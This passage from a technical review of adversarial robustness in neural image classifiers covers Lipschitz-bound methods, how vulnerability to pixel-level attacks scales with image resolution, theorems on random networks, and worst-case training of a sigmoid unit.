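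The proof applies the single-unit argument to each layer in order. If input i of a unit changes by at most ŝᵢε, the pre-activation changes by at most Σᵢ|wᵢ|ŝᵢε. ReLU never increases this change, and the sigmoid reduces it to at most a quarter of its size. The bound therefore holds for every output and every budget ε.

Multiplied out, the bound for a ReLU network is a sum over every path from an input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its absolute weights. The four paths in the example contribute 0.3, 0.1, 1 and 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, proves a similar formula by induction for networks in which some connections skip layers. If a block of layers has Lipschitz constant L and the network adds the block's input to its output, the combined constant is at most 1 + L.

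A simpler bound is the product of the largest absolute row sum of each weight matrix, which is the largest L1 norm of any one unit's weights in that layer. In the example, it is 4 × 2.1 = 8.4. It is never lower than de Alfaro's bound because it is calculated as if every unit in a layer were as sensitive as the most sensitive one.

The product also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but raises the product from 8.4 to 80.4. De Alfaro's bound stays at 2.4 because the weights along each path still multiply to the same value.

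*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that rescaling can make the product of layer norms arbitrarily large for any ReLU network under the L2 norm. For one MNIST network, a numerical search for a better scaling reduced the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. Under the infinity norm, no search is needed, because rescaling every hidden unit to have a bound of 1 makes the product equal to de Alfaro's bound, the lowest value any rescaling can give.

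### Why the bound can be loose

Taking absolute values discards the signs of the weights. Suppose two hidden units both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the output unit subtracts one from the other. Each hidden unit has a bound of 2, so the network has a bound of 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. But the output is always 0, so its true sensitivity is 0.

The bound also doesn't depend on which units can be active together. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its sensitivity is 1. The bound is 2 because it includes both units at full slope, although only one is active at any x other than 0.

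As with a single unit, the bound ignores biases. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a sensitivity of 1, because it rises with slope 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. Changing the second bias from −1 to 0 makes the output constant, with sensitivity 0, yet the bound is 2 in both cases. Kuang and colleagues show that with more hidden units, changing only the biases can move the true L2 constant between zero and a value proportional to the number of units.

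Another example has an inactive unit. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), then z is always 0 because y is never negative, but the bound on its sensitivity to x is 1000 × 1000, or one million.

Such errors can compound from layer to layer. Kuang and colleagues cite experiments in which the product of layer norms was too high by factors of 10² to more than 10²⁰.

### The bound on trained MNIST networks

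De Alfaro calculated the layer-by-layer bound for MNIST networks with layers of 512, 512, 512 and 10 units. He trained some ReLU networks with the bound as a penalty, adding cŝ to the loss, where the constant c sets the penalty's strength:

| Network | Penalty strength c | Bound ŝ |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0 | 1,872,558 |
| ReLU | 0 | 275,296 |
| ReLU | 0.00001 | 986 |
| ReLU | 0.00003 | 646 |
| ReLU | 0.0001 | 383 |
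| ReLU | 0.0003 | 215 |

Each output in these networks depends on the inputs through about 105 billion paths, and the bound adds up their contributions as if none cancelled. For the sigmoid network, the bound is uninformative about realistic attacks, because the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the bound exceeds 1 for any perturbation budget above about 0.0000005.

The sigmoid network has the higher bound despite the factor of 1/4 in each layer, so its weights must be much larger than the ReLU network's. Even so, FGSM with ε = 0.3 reduced both networks' accuracy to below 2%.

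The strongest penalty in the table reduced the ReLU bound by a factor of about 1,280. But when de Alfaro attacked penalised ReLU networks, he found that moderate values of c made them only slightly more robust. With c at 0.001 or above, the networks did no better than random guessing, because training prioritised small weights over classifying the digits.

The improvement is probably small partly because smaller weights also reduce the differences between the outputs for different classes. As with a single unit, an output that starts closer to the decision boundary needs a smaller shift to cross it. A bound of 215 is also too high to guarantee much, since with ε = 0.3 it allows an output to change by up to 64.

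De Alfaro concludes that the bound isn't very useful for comparing the robustness of different architectures. One network of his bell-shaped RBFI units had a bound of 232, similar to the most strongly penalised ReLU network's, but was much more robust. The comparison is slightly indirect, because his attack tests on penalised ReLU networks used smaller networks, with layers of 512, 512 and 10 units.

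Other penalties have worked better. In *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018) calculated a box containing every output an attacker can produce by altering a given training image, and penalised the box's volume. Networks trained this way resisted attacks better than those trained with earlier sensitivity-based methods. Unlike de Alfaro's penalty, which depends only on the weights, this one depends on what the network does near real images.

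A product of layer norms can also be useful in training if the activation function keeps it close to the true Lipschitz constant. Kuang and colleagues replaced ReLU with pairs of sines and cosines and trained networks under a fixed limit on the product. For most of the limits they tested, these classifiers achieved a lower loss than networks built with more elaborate Lipschitz methods. *Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* (2026) likewise chooses activation functions that make the bound tight with respect to the weights. De Alfaro's negative result for his penalty on ReLU networks therefore does not extend to every use of such bounds.

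### Exact computation

Away from the kinks of the ReLUs, the local sensitivity at a single input is the L1 norm of the output's gradient, which takes one pass of backpropagation to compute. Finding the largest sensitivity over a region is difficult because different inputs activate different combinations of units.

In a network with one hidden layer, trying every combination is possible only if the layer is very small. *HiQ-Lip* (He and Xiao, 2025) reports that this took 0.06 seconds for 8 hidden units and 53 seconds for 16, and did not finish within 20 hours for 64.

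Jordan and Dimakis proved that, if the exponential time hypothesis is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the infinity-norm constant even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. The hypothesis is a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve.

Jordan and Dimakis prove the same result for the L1 norm, but the two norms differ for a narrower class of networks, those with one hidden layer of ReLU units and an output that is a convex function of the input. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) collects results that imply that computing the Lipschitz constant of these networks is NP-hard for the infinity norm but takes polynomial time for the L1 norm.

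Jordan and Dimakis nevertheless compute the exact constant for small networks. Their method, LipMIP, uses a variable that must be 0 or 1 to represent whether each ReLU is active. A standard optimisation program then searches for the input in the region where the gradient has the largest L1 norm. The search can take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound.

"Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks" compares LipMIP with faster methods on two kinds of network. The first had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and its Lipschitz constant was computed over a box of half-width 0.1. The second had ten inputs and used synthetic data, and the region was the whole unit hypercube.

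| Method | Time, digits | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 69 s | 0% | 0% |
| LipMIP with fractional variables | 0.23 s | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip, which bounds the gradient layer by layer | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| Product of L2 norms × √n | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |
| Largest gradient at sampled inputs | 0.33 s | −42% | −33% |

Sampling underestimates the constant because it can miss the most sensitive input. The upper bounds can also become less accurate during training, as Jordan and Dimakis found on a synthetic dataset, so a change in a bound may not reflect an equal change in the exact constant.

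### Interval and linear bounds

Interval propagation, introduced earlier for a single layer, takes account of the region around a particular input with little computation. In a network, it applies ReLU to both ends of each pre-activation's interval and passes the results to the next layer. The calculation resembles de Alfaro's, but the intervals can narrow when a ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the resulting bound on the change in output is never larger than ŝε.

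*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) uses these intervals to find ReLUs whose output can't change within the region and leaves them out of the Lipschitz calculation. The resulting local bound is never higher than the global one.

However, interval propagation doesn't record that two units depend on the same inputs. In the cancellation example, suppose the input is (0.05, 0.05) and ε is 0.1. Both pre-activations lie between −0.1 and 0.3, so both hidden outputs lie between 0 and 0.3. Subtracting these intervals gives an output between −0.3 and 0.3, as if one unit could output 0.3 while the other output 0.

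Linear bound propagation accounts for the shared inputs. If a pre-activation z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the method replaces the ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) gives the upper line a slope of u/(u − l), so it meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. Here the upper line is 0.75z + 0.075, and 0.75z is a valid lower line. Both hidden units have the same z, so 0.75z cancels in the subtraction and the output must lie between −0.075 and 0.075.

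| Method | Possible output in the example |
|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer bound | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Interval propagation | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Linear bound propagation | −0.075 to 0.075 |
| True range | 0 |

In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) apply linear bounds to the calculation of the gradient as well. This gives an upper bound on the infinity-norm Lipschitz constant near an image. They compared it with the product of layer norms and with RecurJac, an earlier method that uses intervals where Shi and colleagues use sloping lines. The values are averages over 100 test images:

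| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Time for linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 6 layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

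Shi and colleagues can tighten the bound further by choosing a ReLU that may be active or inactive and bounding the two cases separately. Repeating this reduced the first network's bound from 688 to 397 in 52 seconds but barely changed the second network's. LipMIP had not finished on the first network after 120 seconds, when its upper bound was 14,219, more than four times the simple product.

Smaller regions allow tighter bounds because fewer units can switch on or off. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) demonstrates this under the L2 norm with a 30-layer network whose product of layer norms was about 3 × 10¹⁰. The gradient's norm at the centre of the region was 0.0015, and the method's guaranteed upper bounds approached that value as the region shrank.

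### Bounds over all inputs

Some methods bound the sensitivity over all inputs by allowing every ReLU to be active or inactive independently. The largest gradient norm under this assumption is the formal global Lipschitz constant. It can't be lower than the true constant, but it may include combinations of active units that no input produces. In the cancellation example it is 2, because it allows one hidden unit to be active while the other is inactive. This is lower than de Alfaro's bound of 4 but above the true value of 0.

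*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) introduces GeoLip, which estimates this constant by semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. For networks with one hidden layer, the paper proves a limit on how far the infinity-norm estimate can exceed the formal constant. He and Xiao tested GeoLip on the output for the digit 8 in MNIST networks with 64 units in each hidden layer:

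| Layers | Product of layer norms | GeoLip | Largest gradient among 200,000 random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,289 | 276 | 233 |
| 3 | 8,037 | 465 | 331 |
| 4 | 52,421 | 923 | 455 |
| 5 | 327,219 | 1,463 | 547 |

The true constant lies between the values in the last two columns. The product is therefore at least 4.7 times too high with two layers and at least 224 times too high with five. GeoLip took 42 seconds for the two-layer network and 18 minutes for the five-layer one.

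He and Xiao's method, HiQ-Lip, turns the calculation into a problem for a small quantum computer, which they simulated. For a two-layer network with 256 hidden units, it gave almost the same value as GeoLip in 45 seconds instead of 99. For five layers, it gave 1,513 in 13 seconds, but only with a scaling factor He and Xiao added because the original estimates were too loose. Without that factor the estimate was 26,132, so 1,513 isn't a guaranteed upper bound.

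### Tighter bounds and robustness

Even a much tighter bound may not show which network is more robust. Han and Kim estimated infinity-norm Lipschitz constants near CIFAR-10 images for three networks of the same size. They trained one on attacked images and one with a method that directly optimises provable bounds. For the third, they replaced some influential ReLUs with linear functions. The attack was PGD with ε = 2/255:

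| Training | Local Lipschitz constant | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy proved by a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 65.95 | 80.1% | 63.0% | 36.7% |
| Provable bounds | 20.82 | 61.5% | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| Some ReLUs made linear | 16.63 | 71.1% | 56.4% | 52.0% |

The networks with lower constants had higher proved accuracy, but the network with the highest constant was the most accurate under PGD. PGD can miss successful attacks, and a verifier can fail to prove that a safe image is safe, so the true accuracy under the strongest possible attack should lie between the last two columns. The range is roughly 37% to 63% for the first network and 52% to 56% for the third, so either could be more robust.

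## Do trained networks become easier to attack as their inputs grow?

Image-recognition networks usually become easier to attack as their inputs grow. Researchers have found this both with enlarged copies of small images and with photographs that have more detail at higher resolutions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the effect to network initialisation, while others attribute it to the geometry of the images.

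### The gradient of a newly initialised network

The layer-by-layer bound adds up the absolute contributions of all the paths through a network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead calculate the typical size of the gradient when the weights are random, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel. They make five assumptions:

- Every unit after the inputs has a ReLU, which is inactive half the time regardless of the weights.
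- The units form layers, and no path passes through the same layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and variance 2/m, where m is the number of inputs to its unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Different weights attached to the same unit are uncorrelated.

Standard initialisation satisfies the last three assumptions by design, and the first is usually a good approximation. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, whose skip connections have fixed weights, although the authors expect the same principles to apply to them.

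For a fully connected network with n inputs, each component of an output's gradient provably has a typical size proportional to 1/√n. The gradient's L1 norm sums the sizes of n such components, so it grows as √n. The L1 norm of the loss gradient grows at the same rate, and the number and width of the hidden layers don't affect this rate.

The proof expands the gradient with respect to one input into a sum over all active paths from that input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights. In the expected square of this sum, the products of two different paths average to zero, because the paths separate at some point and then use uncorrelated weights. Only the squares of individual paths remain. Each unit that a path enters multiplies the path's expected square by 1/m, because the weight has variance 2/m and the ReLU is active with probability 1/2.

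Suppose the hidden layers have 512 and 256 units. Each input then has 512 × 256 paths to the output, and each path contributes 1/n × 1/512 × 1/256 on average to the squared derivative of the output with respect to that input. The widths of the hidden layers cancel, so the total is 1/n, and a typical component of the gradient has size 1/√n.

For other layouts, the proof uses a random walk from the output back to the inputs. At each unit, the walk picks one of the incoming connections with equal probability. A path's average contribution equals the probability that the walk follows it, and these probabilities add up to 1. If all n inputs connect to the output in an equivalent way, each input's share is 1/n. Convolutional networks satisfy this condition except near the edges of the image.

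In most networks the output unit has no ReLU, which doubles the mean square of the gradient's components to 2/n. If these components are roughly Gaussian, the gradient's L1 norm is about 2√(n/π), the same as the sensitivity of a single newly initialised ReLU unit. For an MNIST image this is about 32. The layer-by-layer bound for a new network with three hidden layers of 512 units is much larger, about 526,000, because it doesn't account for cancellation.

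The loss gradient also depends on how confident the network is. For each wrong class, take the difference between the gradient of the correct class's output and the gradient of that class's output. The loss gradient is the sum of these differences, each weighted by the probability the network assigns to that wrong class. A network that is confidently right about an image therefore has a smaller loss gradient there.

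#### Average pooling

Many convolutional networks shrink the image with layers that replace each block of a values with their average. These layers have fixed weights of 1/a, which are much smaller than random weights with a typical size of about 1/√a. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that each such layer reduces the gradient by a factor of √a. If averaging alone reduces the image to one value per channel, the L1 norm of the gradient no longer grows with n.

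A test on CIFAR-10 compared three network designs, with 20 networks of each. Networks with average pooling were more robust than those that skipped positions or kept the largest value in each block, and their accuracy was about the same. But they were less robust than the theorem suggested, because their gradients were about ten times as large after training as at initialisation.

### Budgets for different norms and image sizes

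When every value changes by the same amount, the L2 norm of the change depends on the size of the image, but the infinity norm doesn't. To compare attacks fairly, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scale the budget for each p-norm as

ε_p = ε_∞ × n^(1/p).

As the number of inputs n grows, the infinity-norm budget stays fixed, while the L2 budget grows as √n and the L1 budget as n. One justification for this scaling is that the Euclidean length of a natural image also grows roughly as √n with resolution, so the ratio between the lengths of the image and the perturbation stays constant.

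If the attacker's budget keeps the typical change per pixel fixed as the number of inputs n grows, the predicted increase in the loss grows as √n under every p-norm. With a fixed L2 budget, which limits the total length of the change, the predicted increase doesn't grow, because the L2 norm of the gradient doesn't depend on n. A claim that larger images are more vulnerable to L2 attacks therefore depends on which budget is used.

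### Enlarged CIFAR-10 images

The theorem covers only untrained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether its prediction still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. At each size they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters, spacing out the filters' inputs so that each filter covered the same share of the image. They attacked the networks using PGD with an infinity-norm budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of an 8-bit step.

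After ordinary training, the average L1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to √n, which increases eightfold between the smallest and largest images. The attack also succeeded more often on larger images. Accuracy without an attack was the same at every size.

The sensitivity of individual units probably doesn't explain this growth, since each first-layer unit had the same number of inputs at every image size. Larger images have more of these units, and the network's output depends on more pixels through them.

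The growth can't come from the images either, because copied pixels add no information. A classifier that averaged each block of copies would be exactly as robust as one for the original images, but ordinary training didn't produce one.

Adversarial training with PGD slowed the growth in vulnerability with image size and, when strong enough, removed it. Accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the growth disappeared. For a given accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four image sizes, as if they had first shrunk each image back to 32 pixels.

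On training images, the gradients shrank after roughly the first 50 passes through the data and stopped depending on n even without adversarial training. The gradients on test images increased and continued to scale as √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training examples, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at initialisation. Stopping training early reduced vulnerability but also lost the last few points of accuracy.

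#### Photographs in 12 classes

Enlarged images are artificial, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, merging similar categories into 12 classes. They started with images of 256 × 256 pixels and shrank them. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way as before.

Adversarial training, however, gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness at the original resolution than at lower ones. Shrinking photographs before classifying them discards detail that a robustly trained network can use, so it is not the best defence.

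### How accurate is the first-order approximation?

The √n prediction concerns the gradient at the original image, but an attack changes the image by a finite amount. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore tested how well gradients predict vulnerability. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of adversarial training and gradient penalty, then attacked them with perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. Networks with the same average gradient norm were almost equally vulnerable, regardless of the training method.

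To first order, training on an equal mix of original and attacked images amounts to penalising the norm of the loss gradient, which is the L1 norm for infinity-norm attacks. In the experiments, adversarial training and the corresponding gradient penalty gave nearly identical results.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, reach a much less favourable conclusion. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region of inputs that activate the same units. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line crosses between these regions. They applied it to the line between an image and an FGSM example that the network assigned to a different class.

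The line crossed many regions, whereas it would lie in a single region if the linear explanation were literally true. In one comparison of ordinarily trained networks, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as a random direction over the same distance.

Crossing many regions wouldn't matter if the gradient stayed roughly the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. They found a mean error above 250%. They conclude that the tangent plane is a poor approximation and that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

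#### Can both results be right?

The experiments probably used very different perturbation budgets. Sotoudeh and Thakur needed perturbations large enough to change the class, and one of their figures is labeled "FGSM + 3%". If this means 3% of the pixel range, their budget was six times the one in the CIFAR-10 comparison of training methods and nearly forty times the one for the enlarged images.

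The networks also differed, since many of those that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared had been trained adversarially or by a similar method. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robust training made networks more linear, with up to five times fewer regions along a line of the same length.

The first-order approximation was inaccurate even when perturbations were limited to 0.08%. For the largest CIFAR-10 images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradient at the original image was on average only half as large as the gradients around it, so the approximation underestimated the damage by about half. It can still rank networks correctly if it is wrong by a similar factor for all of them.

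An attack can still move in the right direction when the gradient error is 250%. For example, the error is 250% if the gradient becomes 3.5 times as long without changing direction, and FGSM would then do more damage than the tangent plane predicts. An attack needs only enough of the gradient's signs to remain useful, which is a much weaker requirement than an accurate tangent plane.

The two results are therefore compatible. Sotoudeh and Thakur refute the claim that an image and its adversarial example normally lie in the same linear region. But the gradient can still be a good direction for the attack and a useful way to compare networks, even where it gives a very poor estimate of how much the loss will change.

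### Theorems about random networks

Several theorems, all about L2 perturbations, show that a small step along the gradient changes the sign of the output in networks with random weights. For inputs of length √n, a step of roughly constant length is usually enough, as with a random linear function.

Daniely and Shacham proved that such perturbations exist for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to two-layer networks with more units than inputs and shows that one gradient step is enough to find such a perturbation.

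Bartlett and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others. They show that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around the input. The ball can contain many kinks, but each makes little difference in a wide network. This is another reason why the number of linear regions is a poor measure of how nonlinear a network is.

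Depth has to be limited, however, because Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function if the number of layers grows fast enough with n. No small perturbation can then reverse the sign of its output.

The earlier theorems didn't cover extremely wide networks, so it was unclear whether enough width would make a network robust. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width and allowed many activation functions besides ReLU. Their proof requires the network to be approximately linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

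These theorems use the L2 norm, but they also have a consequence for infinity-norm attacks. Montanari and Wu show that the gradient of a random two-layer network is nearly Gaussian. With 150,528 inputs whose root mean square is 1, a step of L2 length 1 in a Gaussian direction typically changes the most affected input by only about 0.012. If that step reverses the sign of the output, a perturbation of about 0.012 in the infinity norm is enough to reverse it.

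#### From random to trained networks

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) considers networks whose weights stay close to their initial values during training. Theorists study this "lazy" regime because they can prove that training succeeds in it. For two-layer ReLU networks with inputs of length 1, the paper proves that changing the input by one gradient step with a length of order 1/√n is usually enough to reverse the output. This holds for all weights within the allowed distance of their initial values, so no training method can avoid it without moving the weights further.

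For n inputs, the theorem requires at least n^2.4 hidden units but no more than a constant times exp(n^0.24). If that constant is 1, both conditions can hold only with about three million inputs or more, far more than an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image has. The experiments are therefore more informative for ordinary images. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of trained two-layer networks fell sharply at perturbation lengths around 1/√n, and that networks became more robust when their weights could move further from initialisation.

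*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar result from the data a network has to fit. In its simplest example, each of n training images consists of n random Gaussian values and has its own class. The network must output 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others.

If the network is linear, the weights for one class must be perpendicular to the n − 1 images from the other classes, which leaves only one direction. The remaining image has length about √n, but its component in that direction has length only about 1, so an L2 perturbation of roughly constant length can change its class. A classifier that assigns each input the class of the nearest training image could withstand a perturbation of length about √(n/2).

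Gao and colleagues therefore attribute fragility more to the gradient's direction than to its size, unlike Simon-Gabriel's group. This example depends on having about as many training images as inputs. With half as many images as inputs, an image would typically have a component of length √(n/2) that the other images don't share, and a suitable linear network could use all of it. Later theorems in the paper allow far more images than inputs.

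### Is the geometry of the data to blame?

Another group of theorems assumes that the data fill the input space fairly evenly, but makes almost no assumptions about the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trace this approach to work by Gilmer and colleagues, who studied points on concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space.

Shafahi and colleagues proved the version most relevant to images. It relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of most points in a high-dimensional space to lie close to any sufficiently large set. For example, for any set that fills half the volume of the unit cube, less than 0.0004% of the cube is more than a distance of 2 from the set, even though the cube's diagonal is 388 when n = 150,528.

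Suppose a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, and let U be the highest probability density of that class. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state the theorem, a random image of the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If U stays bounded as n grows, a fixed L2 budget is enough to attack almost every image, and the required change per pixel approaches zero.

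The result has little bearing on infinity-norm attacks with small budgets. For example, a classifier might check only whether the first pixel is above 0.5. If that pixel is 0.9, an attacker has to lower it by 0.4 to change the classification. The root-mean-square change over the whole image shrinks as the number of pixels grows, but the infinity norm of the change stays at 0.4.

Montanari and Wu also point out that arguments of this kind explain why adversarial examples exist, but not why an attacker can find them so easily with a single gradient step.

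#### Do images fill the space?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that real images aren't spread evenly over the input space. Neighbouring pixels become more strongly correlated at higher resolutions, so extra pixels should make classification easier. Their experiment with enlarged images supports this objection, because vulnerability rose even though the information in the images stayed the same.

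Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much space each class occupies. They drew a box around all the images in a class, with its sides aligned to the directions in which the images varied most, and expressed the box's volume as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96.

At these values, the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful guarantee for realistic attacks. With λ = 0.80, the guarantee would require a root-mean-square change per pixel of about half the range from black to white. The attacks in the study typically needed between 0.1% and 1% of that range.

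The volumes are rough estimates, because the researchers had to generate at least 30,000 altered copies of images per class to calculate them. A small volume also doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since the classes might still lie very close together. But the measurements undermine the assumption that the theorem uses to show that adversarial examples are inevitable.

#### Directions that the data do not use

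Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, consider both the geometry of the data and the effects of training. Images have far more pixels than independent ways of varying. MNIST digits have 784 pixels, but three estimation methods put their intrinsic dimension between 13 and 38.

For a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence on clustered data, the infinity-norm change needed to cause an error provably approaches zero as the gap between the two dimensions grows. Under the L2 norm, the required change levels off instead. As with a tilted boundary, the network classifies ordinary data correctly, but an attacker can exploit its weights in directions that contain none of the underlying signal. During training, these weights act like extra biases.

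The theorem has the same limitation as the linear regression example with rescaled inputs. Each value of the signal shrinks as inputs are added, but the attacker's budget doesn't.

Haldar and colleagues avoided this problem by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which increased the number of pixels without changing the original ones. Convolutional networks trained on the larger images were less robust under both norms, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, showed the same pattern for infinity-norm attacks. As with copied pixels, the border contained no information about the class, so training must have made the networks depend on it in a way an attacker could use.

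### Recent measurements of image resolution

In the largest of these resolution studies, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on three image collections at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They shrank high-resolution originals to these sizes, so the larger versions contained real detail that the smaller ones lacked. For each network, they found the mean squared change per input value that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had originally classified correctly.

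If the required L2 length stayed constant, the root-mean-square change would fall as 1/√n, or by a factor of 6.25 between the smallest and largest images. The table converts the results for photographs of 30 kinds of food into 8-bit steps:

| Network | Change needed at 64 pixels | Change needed at 400 pixels | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.90 steps | 0.17 steps | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
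| EfficientNet | 0.86 | 0.23 | 3.7 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 0.51 | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

All five networks became easier to attack as their inputs grew, but more slowly than 1/√n predicts. The rate depended heavily on the task. When the task was to identify which of ten AI systems had generated a picture, the change needed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 fell by a factor of about 11.5. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger when a classifier relies on weak cues.

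Adversarial training made the food classifier much more robust at every input size, but the classifier was still easier to attack at larger sizes. This differs from the result for enlarged CIFAR-10 images, although the training methods also differed. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class also became easier at higher resolutions.

The CLIP results show that the number of inputs to the network can't be the whole explanation. CLIP resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it, so the network had the same number of inputs in all four cases. One possible reason for the trend is that a larger original gives the attacker finer control over the resized picture.

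These measurements use mean squared change, which corresponds to the L2 norm. Haldar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side, with 30 repetitions at each size. The networks were more vulnerable at higher resolutions to PGD attacks with infinity-norm budgets of up to 16/255. The number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while estimates of the images' intrinsic dimension barely changed.

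#### Models that read images and text

The evidence is thinner for models that process both images and text. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study that attacked several such models with PGD. Neither increasing the resolution of the part that processes images nor using a larger language model made the models more robust. This doesn't establish that vulnerability grows with resolution.

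*REVAL* (2025), an evaluation of image-and-text models, reports that they are less sensitive to image perturbations when the original image has a higher resolution. This doesn't contradict the other findings, because the result comes from its tests of ordinary image corruption, not deliberate attacks. Random changes largely cancel in a weighted sum, so a model can be less sensitive to noise at high resolution and still be easier to attack.

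## Can training or a different kind of unit stop the growth?

Changing the unit can stop the growth. Some units have the same sensitivity with ten inputs as with a million, although networks built from them are harder to train. Training ordinary units on attacked inputs is more common. This makes networks much harder to fool, but it doesn't necessarily lower the sensitivity of any unit.

### Training a sigmoid unit against the worst case

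For logistic regression, we can write down the loss under the worst possible attack exactly. Label the two classes y = 1 and y = −1, and let the sigmoid's output be the probability of class 1. The ordinary loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))).

The product y(w·x + b) is positive when the unit classifies the example correctly, and the loss shrinks as the product grows. An attacker wants the product to be as small as possible, and the sign perturbation lowers it by exactly ε‖w‖₁. The worst-case loss is therefore

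log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

Adversarial training of this unit minimises the average of this expression over the training examples, without any search for attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues derive the same loss but misplace y in the exponent, which they print as y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b). This is correct for y = 1, but for y = −1 it subtracts ε‖w‖₁ instead of adding it, so the attack appears to lower the loss. For the earlier unit with z = 1, ‖w‖₁ = 4 and a budget of 0.1, an example of class −1 has an ordinary loss of 1.31. The attack raises it to 1.62, but the printed formula gives 1.04.

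The corrected loss depends on the distance to the decision boundary, ε* = |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁. If we count ε* as negative for misclassified examples, the exponent becomes

(ε − ε*)‖w‖₁.

If ε* is larger than ε for every training example, doubling the weights and the bias leaves every ε* unchanged and lowers every loss, so training keeps increasing ‖w‖₁. If some examples lie closer to the boundary than ε, larger weights increase their losses, which eventually limits the weights. Adversarial training of a classifier therefore favors a boundary more than ε away from the data, and the unit's sensitivity can rise in the process. In linear regression, by contrast, the targets fix the scale of the weights, so adversarial training can limit their L1 norm.

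### Why an L1 penalty is harsher

The adversarial term ε‖w‖₁ looks like an L1 weight penalty, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss for some constant λ, except that the adversarial term is inside the logarithm.

The slope of log(1 + e^t) is σ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. If ‖w‖₁ rises slightly while y(w·x + b) stays the same, the worst-case loss rises by that amount times

ε × σ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

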